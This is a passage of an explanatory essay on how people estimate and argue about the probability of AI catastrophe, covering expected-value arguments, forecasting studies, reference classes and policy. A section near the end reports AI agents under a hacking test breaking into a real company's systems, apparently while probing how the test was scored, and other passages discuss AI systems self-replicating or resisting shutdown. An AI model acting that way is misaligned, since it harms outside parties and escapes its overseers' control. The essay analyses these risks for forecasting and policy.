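On these figures, humanity will probably do well, but the average outcome is worse than extinction. Removing the risk of extinction would lower the expected value further, to about −4.2, if its 28% probability were shared between the other two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Cutting the chance of a terrible future from 2% to 1% would raise the expected value to +2, even if extinction became one percentage point more likely. Someone who accepts figures like these should care more about what kind of civilisation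 survives than about whether one survives.

The dispute is about whether the −500 and the 2% are reasonable. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as equally intense happiness. If all experience is equally intense, a future is worse than nothing when suffering makes up more than a fifth of experience at a weight of 4, or more than about 9% at a weight of 10. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, so he suspects that working on them is usually a lower priority than making good futures better, though he is far from certain.

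On critical-level views in moral philosophy, a life adds value only if its total wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and it subtracts value if it falls short. A future full of digital minds that enjoy their work but run for only an hour could then be worse than extinction, even though none of them suffers.

### Could AI successors have value of their own?

AI could replace humans with minds that matter morally. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by defining extinction as the end of the human population without a morally valuable successor. Under that definition, a takeover that killed every human but left behind a flourishing civilisation of AI systems would not count as extinction.

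Whether such a civilisation would have value depends partly on facts nobody knows and partly on what makes a life go well. If the AI systems achieved their goals but had no experiences, their civilisation would be worth nothing on the view that wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, but it might be worth a great deal on the view that wellbeing consists of getting what one wants. People who think knowledge and friendship are good in themselves could disagree about whether a system without experiences can have either.

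Suppose someone thinks an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening, and that if it does, the AI successors' future has a 20% chance of being as valuable as ours and an 80% chance of being worthless. The expected loss is then 8% of the future's value rather than 10%. But if the successors might also suffer, the loss could be greater than 10%.

A reader commenting on *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* asked why someone who thinks only pleasure and suffering matter should oppose an AI that destroys humanity, unless doing so lowers total happiness. Another commenter replied that caution would still be essential, because whatever idea of happiness people built into such an AI might be impossible to correct later. This is a good reason to delay any handover, but it doesn't settle whether a careful one would be acceptable. Someone who thinks killing people is wrong, whatever replaces them, would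 reject even a careful handover.

### Do tiny probabilities dominate the sum?

When a calculation includes astronomical numbers, very improbable outcomes can outweigh everything else. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to create an enormous number of happy lives in return. However little you believe him, he can name a number large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Yudkowsky, who devised the puzzle, presented it as an unsolved problem. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to the near certainty of a substantial good.

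After attending a conference of effective altruists, Matthews accused supporters of AI safety work of reasoning in this way. He doubted that anyone could tell whether their chance of success was 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* replies that he gave no reason to think the chance was below one in a hundred. It quotes a comparison with volunteers in American presidential campaigns, whom few people call irrational even though their chance of changing the result is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000.

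The reply is much stronger on the chance of a catastrophe than on the chance that one person can prevent it. AI researchers' median estimate of 10% is not tiny, and neither is the superforecasters' 0.38%. A society deciding whether building advanced AI is worth the risk is weighing odds of this size. A donor with $1,000 may face odds more like those Matthews described, and commenters on the reply complained that it offered little evidence about how much such a donation would achieve.

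Governments and large funders fall between the two. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Greaves and MacAskill gives the example of spending $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If there are 100 trillion future lives, as in the modest example, the spending saves a billion lives on average, at $1 each, but has a 99.999% chance of achieving nothing. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections to their view. They answer that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences. For instance, someone who always refuses long shots must at some point turn down a vastly greater good because its probability is very slightly lower.

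A very large possible future can also dominate the estimate even when it is very unlikely. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10³⁸ lives is worth 10²⁹ lives on average, a million billion times as much as the 100 trillion lives on Earth. If someone includes that chance, the scenario she considers least likely determines her result. She can check for this by leaving out every scenario with a probability below, say, one in a million. In the modest example, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is still worth thousands of years of delay.

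### When nobody can predict the long-run effects

Leaving out improbable scenarios doesn't help if the likely ones are too hard to evaluate. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, starts with the trivial case of helping an old woman across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, then others they pass, and eventually changes which children are conceived. One of those children, or a distant descendant, might become a murderous dictator.

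These effects won't cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total will typically be about 80 away from zero, which is far larger than a foreseeable benefit of 1. So nobody can be much more than 50% sure that helping the woman will turn out better than not helping her.

But the unforeseeable effects do cancel in the expected value. For every way that helping her could lead to a dictator, there is an equally plausible way that not helping her could. Greaves argues that it is reasonable to give such exact counterparts equal probability, even though an unrestricted principle of indifference leads to contradictions. So only the foreseeable benefit affects which choice has the higher expected value.

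She contrasts this with giving away bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population for generations, and that effect could be good or bad and could matter more than the lives saved directly. Here there are arguments on each side, about overpopulation and underpopulation, and they aren't symmetrical. She calls this complex cluelessness, meaning that we have some reasons to expect much better long-run effects from one action, different reasons to expect much better effects from the other, and no clear way to weigh them.

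Advanced AI fits this description because it might end poverty and protect humanity from other disasters, or make a tyranny permanent and create digital minds that suffer. The argument that AI would prevent a pandemic and the argument that it would entrench a dictator are not symmetrical. Greaves rejects the idea that inconclusive arguments for and against a claim require equal confidence in the claim and its negation, so complex cluelessness does not support a 50/50 estimate.

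Being clueless about the value of building AI is different from thinking that the good and bad effects balance evenly. If the expected value were exactly zero, learning of one more minor benefit should make a person favour building it. A clueless person would still not know what to think, because the benefit is trivial compared with her doubts about the rest. Greaves considers representing cluelessness with a range of probabilities, some of which give a positive expected value and others a negative one.

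Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, extends the problem to outcomes nobody has thought of yet. He argues that we can't assume these cancel out, because discovering one new possibility should change our expectations about the rest. People who try to improve the distant future have also repeatedly found considerations that reversed their conclusions. He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other based on all their consequences for everyone.

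In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) thinks this confuses a hard question with an unanswerable one. He is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad overall than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. He also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects. A commenter objects that survivors of a nuclear war might become more peaceful, and that evolution has taught us to judge the danger of cliffs but not the effects of our actions over the rest of time. Chappell answers that every philosophical position eventually rests on judgements that somebody could dispute.

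His rule of thumb is plausible for saving a life. It gives less guidance about advanced AI, whose visible effects include both new medicines and a risk of killing everyone. It still suggests, though, that a launch likely to kill everyone alive is also bad in the long run.

DiGiovanni thinks a person can still care about honesty or compassion, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. He also notes that people who think they can legitimately set aside consequences they are clueless about should arguably focus on the near term. For AI, that means asking how much longer and better the lives of people alive today would be.

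## How can people with different starting points argue about the number?

Two people can look at the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree because they started from different priors. To make progress, they need to know whether they disagree about their priors or about how to weigh the evidence. A dispute about priors is mostly about which past cases resemble advanced AI. A dispute about the evidence is about how surprising each new event would be if AI were dangerous, and how surprising it would be if AI were safe.

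### What the prior does

Suppose a finding is four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Bayes' rule then multiplies everyone's odds of catastrophe by four.

| Estimate before | Odds before | Odds after | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 4 to 99 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |

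The finding adds 30 percentage points to the first estimate and about three to the third. Someone who went from 50% to 80% gave the finding the same weight as a colleague who went from 1% to 4%, but may think the colleague is ignoring the evidence. The first person's odds were 99 times the colleague's both before and after the finding.

Enough evidence can mostly overcome even this difference. After five independent findings of the same strength, the two people would be at 99.9% and 91%, which is close enough for most purposes. But this works only if such findings turn up before the catastrophe and both people interpret them the same way.

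### Which past cases count?

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. Advanced AI has no obvious one. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of candidates and worked out what each implies about superhuman AI over fifty years. He describes the work as rough and full of judgement calls. These are some of his figures for extinction:

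| Reference class | What he estimates | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0% to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% |

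The highest average is over a thousand times the lowest, so the choice of reference class can matter more than any later evidence. No weighting of these four averages gives a starting point above 6.7%. Freitas-Groff concludes that most reference classes don't support an extinction risk above one half.

They do support a higher estimate for loss of control. His averages for the share of humanity's resources that AI would end up controlling are between 16% and 26%, compared with 0.03% to 4% for extinction by 2070. He expects the existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of power, to lie between the two.

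Past inventions seem the most natural comparison, but none has ever killed everyone, so their base rate has to come from a formula. Freitas-Groff uses a relative of Laplace's rule of succession that starts from half a success and half a failure. After n inventions that killed nobody off, it gives the next one a probability of

0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimate is 0.6% with 81 threatening inventions and about 6% with seven, so it depends on how many inventions once seemed capable of ending humanity, which is a matter of opinion. A short list also rules out very little. Even if each of seven inventions had carried a 48% risk of ending humanity, there would have been a 1% chance of surviving them all.

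Sceptics often prefer a different class, failed predictions of doom, such as Y2K, the fear that computers would break down when the year 2000 began. The record of such predictions is a good reason to distrust a vivid story, but it is weak evidence in two ways. Anyone alive to count predictions of human extinction will find that all of them failed, however dangerous the past really was. And some predictions fail because people act on them. Programmers spent years repairing date code before 2000, so Y2K may be better evidence that people respond to warnings than that warnings are baseless.

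People who worry about AI are more likely to compare it to the arrival of humans, after which many large animals died out. This comparison helps test Carlsmith's argument that capable agents tend to seek resources whatever their goals, because the same should be true of capable animals, and we can check that against the history of species. But developers design AI and can test it before release, which no one could do with humans. Most species have also survived us. Someone who gets 50% from this comparison has to explain why humans would fare like the large animals that died out rather than like the average species.

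Critics call this kind of exchange "reference-class tennis", in which each side responds with the reference class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that people can use the exercise to see which comparison they must rely on to reach a high or a low number. For example, someone who puts more weight on what humans did to other animals should be more worried.

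The argument becomes more productive when people ask what caused the outcome in each reference class and whether AI shares that cause. For example, a car with a faulty brake is dangerous until the manufacturer recalls it. The history of product defects is too reassuring if a misaligned AI system would resist a recall, while the history of species is too alarming if the system would be as easy to switch off as today's software. Both sides can then argue about whether AI systems will resist being switched off, which people can test.

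### Does evidence help before the catastrophe?

Some people think no amount of testing will settle the matter. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on an online forum, gives a mathematical version of this view. In the essay, a probability is "canonical" if reasonable people with different theories would converge on it given the evidence. The risk of a huge asteroid strike is canonical even though nobody has witnessed one, because everyone accepts the same physics and each new observation of an orbit narrows the estimate.

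According to the essay, AI is different because a world heading for disaster and a world heading for safety can look identical until near the end. In that case, another year without a catastrophe is about equally likely in both worlds, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and everyone keeps their prior.

Priors may depend on how people describe the world. In one formal theory of reasoning, each extra bit of computer code needed to state a hypothesis halves its prior probability. A person whose basic concepts include "a system that deceives its trainers" can describe an AI takeover briefly. If someone with different concepts needs ten extra bits, she starts with a probability about a thousand times lower (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Two careful people could therefore start with very different probabilities, but nobody has measured the length of either description, so this example doesn't show how much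 they should differ.

According to the essay, people can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Suppose a new model finds a large number of unknown security flaws. One observer concludes that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, while another thinks the scare will prompt governments to act in time. If enough of the news supports both readings, more of it can widen their disagreement.

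The opposing view is that people already have strong evidence, because they know a lot about algorithms, economics and politics. The inhabitants of a planet that had never been hit by a meteor could still use physics to predict what a moon-sized one would do. Similarly, we know how developers train AI systems, how companies behave when a rival is ahead, and how quickly governments regulate a new industry. Theories of doom and of safety both make claims about these things, and some of the claims are wrong.

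The essay's argument is sound if both theories predict the same events, but most real theories predict different ones. Suppose a pessimist who expects disaster also expects a 20% chance each year of a smaller accident in which an escaped AI system kills people, while an optimist expects 1%. Five years without such an accident would have a probability of about 33% on the pessimist's view and 95% on the optimist's, a likelihood ratio of almost 3 in the optimist's favour. Priors dominate only if the pessimist expects no warning at all. In that case she should say so, because she can't count warnings as support for her view either.

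Knowledge of economics and politics is limited as evidence because people disagree about which facts about companies and governments matter and what they imply. The meteor is easy because everyone agrees on the physics. The essay proposes agreeing in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower everyone's estimate. One of its examples is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing power by itself.

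### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to find such events. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

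The participants read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each summarised the other's views. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Their main task was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change a person's estimate. Most had to have an answer by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. For each, they estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did.

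At the start, the median sceptic put the risk of such a catastrophe at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, still about 20 points apart. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how politicians and the public had reacted to AI that spring. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, so an argument about base rates can change someone's estimate.

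Sceptics and concerned participants could each summarise the other group's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between them. Sceptics doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning and thought killing everyone would be hard. Concerned participants thought survival needed many things to go right, and that humans don't know how to control a powerful system's goals.

### The best crux they found

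The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux's effect with a typical pair of participants, under invented names.

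| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Averaging the pair's odds of a yes gives a probability of about 22%. The gap they should expect in 2030 is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. One of the best questions that 22 people could find in two months would close about one point of a gap of nearly 23. (With a different measure of disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues put it at 1.2 points.)

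Even that point comes from Yael becoming less worried if nothing happens. A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart in percentage points, because Yael starts from a much higher number. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. Sceptics in general said theory didn't persuade them but a real demonstration would.

Other questions were poor cruxes. Whether the American economy will grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the typical member of either group, and neither did a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release. Participants disagreed about what it would mean for the risk if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said this would make a catastrophe more likely, often because it would mean that AI had become very powerful. Eight said it would make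 one less likely, for example because people would have to control an AI well to get so much work out of it. The other four wouldn't change their estimates.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. A question like this can widen the gap, because the expected answer is no and only one side's estimate depends on it.

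The participants' forecasts of their own reactions were also unreliable. One question asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the estimate for a world without the disasters. The groups were small and chosen because they disagreed, so the study can't show how the wider public or most AI researchers would respond to the arguments.

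### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives (below 4 out of 10).

| When AI first causes one of these disasters | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
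| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants). They differed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

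Sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. A few important tasks might continue to require people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the other group.

Much of the argument about the number is therefore about speed. A sceptic who says 0.12% might think a terrible outcome quite likely in the long run, but expect humanity to have centuries to prepare for it. The groups' estimates in the table are also closer partly because they cover a wider range of disasters, so the table doesn't mean that the groups nearly agree about extinction.

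### Who has been right so far?

If the dispute is partly about the speed of AI progress, it makes sense to check who has predicted it better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts from the Institute's 2022 tournament with what happened. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

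Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Across the olympiad and three standard tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

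Across all the questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Experts in other fields had been too hopeful. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. Someone who always trusted the group predicting faster change would have done well on AI and badly on climate technology.

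Someone who is unsure which group to trust about AI can treat the olympiad result as evidence. The experts gave it a probability of 8.6%, which is 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. If she trusted the groups equally before, she should now give the experts' view of AI about 79% of the weight. Using the 2022 medians of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, her estimate of the risk of extinction would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%.

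Even this small change assumes that a group that was right about mathematics is more reliable about extinction, and the tournament's data give little support for that. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks. So far, we can't use participants' accuracy to decide whose p(doom) to believe, though only 38 questions have answers and few of those concern AI.

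In the newer forecasts, the two groups moved closer together on how important AI will be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), people who had taken part in 2025 again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap.

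Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI will improve. In spring 2026 they forecast the longest software task an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Superforecasters now expect eight-hour tasks by 2028 and experts by 2030, so superforecasters, who expected slower progress than experts did in 2022, now expect faster progress on this question.

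### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who disagree about AI can learn more from this by asking how probable such an incident was on each view before it happened than by deciding straight away that it proves one side right.

The participants in the 2023 study had forecast something similar, which gives us a rare written record. They forecast whether, by 2030, a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own AI systems after the system sought power. The system had to have cost at least $10 million, and hacking on its own initiative was one of the behaviours that counted. The incident is close to this but doesn't settle the question, which also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system itself. The last two rows of the table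 follow from the first three if we treat each group's medians as one person's answers.

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens by 2030 | 30% | 5% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe if it does | 30% | 0.20% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 17.8% | 0.12% |
| Risk before knowing | 21.4% | 0.124% |
| Likelihood ratio if it happens | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The first figure in the fourth row is 30% × 30% + 70% × 17.8%. The ratio of about 1.6 is the concerned group's odds after the event (0.43) divided by their odds before it (0.27).

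Both groups would have treated the event as almost equally strong evidence, but it would have raised one group's estimate by nearly nine percentage points and the other's by less than a tenth of a point.

An undecided observer would learn more from the event than either group. The concerned group had given it six times the probability that the sceptics had. If she had trusted the groups equally beforehand, she would now give the concerned group's view a probability of about 86%, and her estimate of the risk would rise from 11% to 26%. That jump is probably too large, because the calculation treats each group's beliefs as a single package and the event bears on only some of them. The sceptics may have been wrong about how soon AI systems would attack real companies and still be right that killing everyone is hard.

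The details of the real incident also affect the ratio. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, so some attempt at hacking was likely whether or not AI will ever be dangerous. METR investigated and reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Such a failure could happen in a world where AI stays controllable, because people there also run careless tests. But the agents attacked a real company outside the test, which is what people who expect a loss of control had warned about. A ratio between 1 and 3 seems reasonable, and anyone who uses 20 would need to explain why such an incident was so improbable in a safe world.

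OpenAI responded to the incident by publishing a report and pausing part of its training for two weeks, and this response is a separate piece of evidence. A sceptic whose argument relies on society reacting to warnings should say how probable the response was on each view, and whether the pause was longer or shorter than she expected. The many articles about the incident add little evidence, since they describe the same event.

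### A procedure

Two people who want to argue about their estimates can go through these steps together:

1. Fix the question. They agree on what counts as a catastrophe, by when, and whether they are assuming that somebody builds advanced AI. "Permanent" needs particular care, because nobody can observe that humanity will never recover. The 2023 study counted a collapse only if it lasted a million years.
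2. State the prior. Each names a starting number and the past cases it comes from, leaving out any evidence that will appear in the next step.
3. Itemise the evidence. For each item, each person says how probable it was if AI will cause a catastrophe and how probable if it won't. Each item assumes the earlier ones, so that nobody counts the same fact twice.
4. Name the cruxes. They look for questions that will have an answer soon, that could go either way, and that would move at least one of them.
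5. Say in advance what would move the estimate, in which direction and how far.

Suppose Nadia starts at 50% and Tom at 1%. All the numbers here are invented.

| Evidence | Nadia's ratio | Tom's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI has improved faster than forecasters expected | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| AI agents attacked a real company during a test | 2 | 1.6 |
| The developer reported it and paused some training | 0.8 | 0.5 |
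| Nobody can reliably check what goals a system has | 2 | 1.5 |
| All four, multiplied together | 4 | 1.5 |

Nadia ends at 80% and Tom at 1.5%. If Tom accepted all of Nadia's ratios, he would rise only to 3.9%, and if she accepted all of his, she would fall to 60%. Most of the gap comes from their priors, so arguing about the attack would hardly change it.

They should therefore go back to the second step. Tom based his 1% on past inventions, so Nadia can ask how many he counted and whether any of them could act on its own. Nadia based her 50% on animals that humans drove to extinction, so Tom can point out that Freitas-Groff's average for that class is 6.7%. If she replies that her real reason is that an AI system's goals are hard to check, she has counted that reason twice, once in her prior and again in the last row of evidence.

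For the fifth step, they choose the METR question about systems that can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Nadia puts the chance of a yes at 50% and writes down that her estimate would move to 86% if it happens and 74% if it doesn't. Tom puts the chance at 10% and writes down 6% and 1%. Weighted by those chances, each person's two numbers average out to their present estimate, as they should. Because Nadia has written down 74%, she can't later explain away years without a yes by saying that the systems were hiding their abilities.

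They should also date the page and reread it later, because people are bad at predicting their own reactions. In the 2023 study, concerned participants often said that new policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet within two months some had lowered their numbers because governments were paying attention.

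## Should policy rest on these probabilities?

Governments shouldn't base AI policy on one overall probability of catastrophe, because nobody can show that any published estimate is reliable. But they can't avoid judging how serious the risk is, since leaving AI alone is also a policy. They can often make a good decision without agreeing on a number, especially if they know how much each measure would change the risk.

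### The case against using the numbers

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), made the best-known case against basing policy on these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept forecasts of human extinction from AI as academic work but object to governments relying on them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number alone is not enough. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence.

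Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases can't be used to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, because none is similar enough. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a slightly different group might change the result by 20%, but the estimate is still accurate enough to set a price. Freitas-Groff's averages support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they differ by a factor of over a thousand depending on which cases AI is compared to.

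A good theory can make it possible to estimate a probability without past cases, as it does for large asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

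The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero. These two groups still disagreed by a factor of at least 100 after months of trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave and found speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

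### Why a good record proves little

People often trust a forecaster's judgement because she has been right before. But success on short-range questions may not carry over to predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a statistical problem. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never reports less than 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

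Her scores would barely worsen. If she says 1% and the event doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.01², or 0.0001, where zero is perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better Brier score.

The figure of a trillion applies only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both alike, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. But the 2022 tournament had only 172, so nobody can yet tell from a forecaster's ordinary record whether she exaggerates very small risks.

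Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors are overestimates. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also give an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number.

They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI. That is reasonable if only the freedom to build AI is at stake, but a company that releases a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly compares AI executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled mostly with other people's lives.

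### Uncertainty doesn't make the risk small

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that uncertainty weakens their own argument too. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Véliz has a similar difficulty. She says predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", but also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

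In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again reject cost-benefit analysis that uses these probabilities. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. They don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to tell us whether it will happen.

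The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to improve much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that forecasts of nuclear war have the same weaknesses. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two teams of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. The group accepts that AI is harder to forecast but calls this a difference of degree.

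Its main objection is that some people treat great uncertainty as a reason to act as if they were certain of safety. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. Some people extended the growth curve and expected a pandemic. Others thought such disasters were rare and that too many assumptions were unproven, but anyone who waited for proof prepared too late.

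One example picked in hindsight can't show how often such warnings are right, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. Epidemiologists also had records of earlier pandemics and a theory of how viruses spread, and Narayanan and Kapoor say AI forecasters have no equivalent. Still, the example shows that waiting for good evidence can do harm. YR4 supports this too, because a speculative 2% was a good reason to keep measuring.

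The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that existential threats are a valid concern and that he is glad people research them. He expects AI to change the world over decades. His and Kapoor's main objection is to restricting its development based on these forecasts.

### Does stating a number help?

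People who defend forecasts of unique events point out that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words can be vaguer than numbers. Two officials might both call a risk "low" when one means 10% and the other means one in 10,000, and they could argue about policy without noticing the difference.

Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. The forecaster who was confident in 50%, for example, turned out to be assuming a 45% chance of a deadly AI accident within five years.

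Changes in an estimate can be informative too. While commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. But those forecasters could draw on troop movements and earlier Russian attacks, and they soon found out whether they were right, whereas people forecasting AI extinction have no comparable evidence or quick feedback.

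Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of nearer AI milestones, as long as the question is well defined. They agreed with Metaculus's 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it meant little for policy because the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example of how a number can mislead. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

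This describes many headlines fairly, but if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have learned that she saw a 15% chance of doom. A number is useful when it comes with a definition of the event, a deadline, a range and the reasons behind it. Without these, it mostly makes a guess look more precise than it is.

### A range instead of one number

Some philosophers represent ignorance with a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. An official might, for example, consider every estimate of catastrophe from 2% to 40% reasonable and have no basis for favouring the middle of the range. Whether that range is precise enough depends on the decision she faces.

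Let p be the probability of catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, f the share of the risk that a policy removes and C the policy's cost. The policy is worthwhile when p × f × L is greater than C, or

p > C / (f × L)

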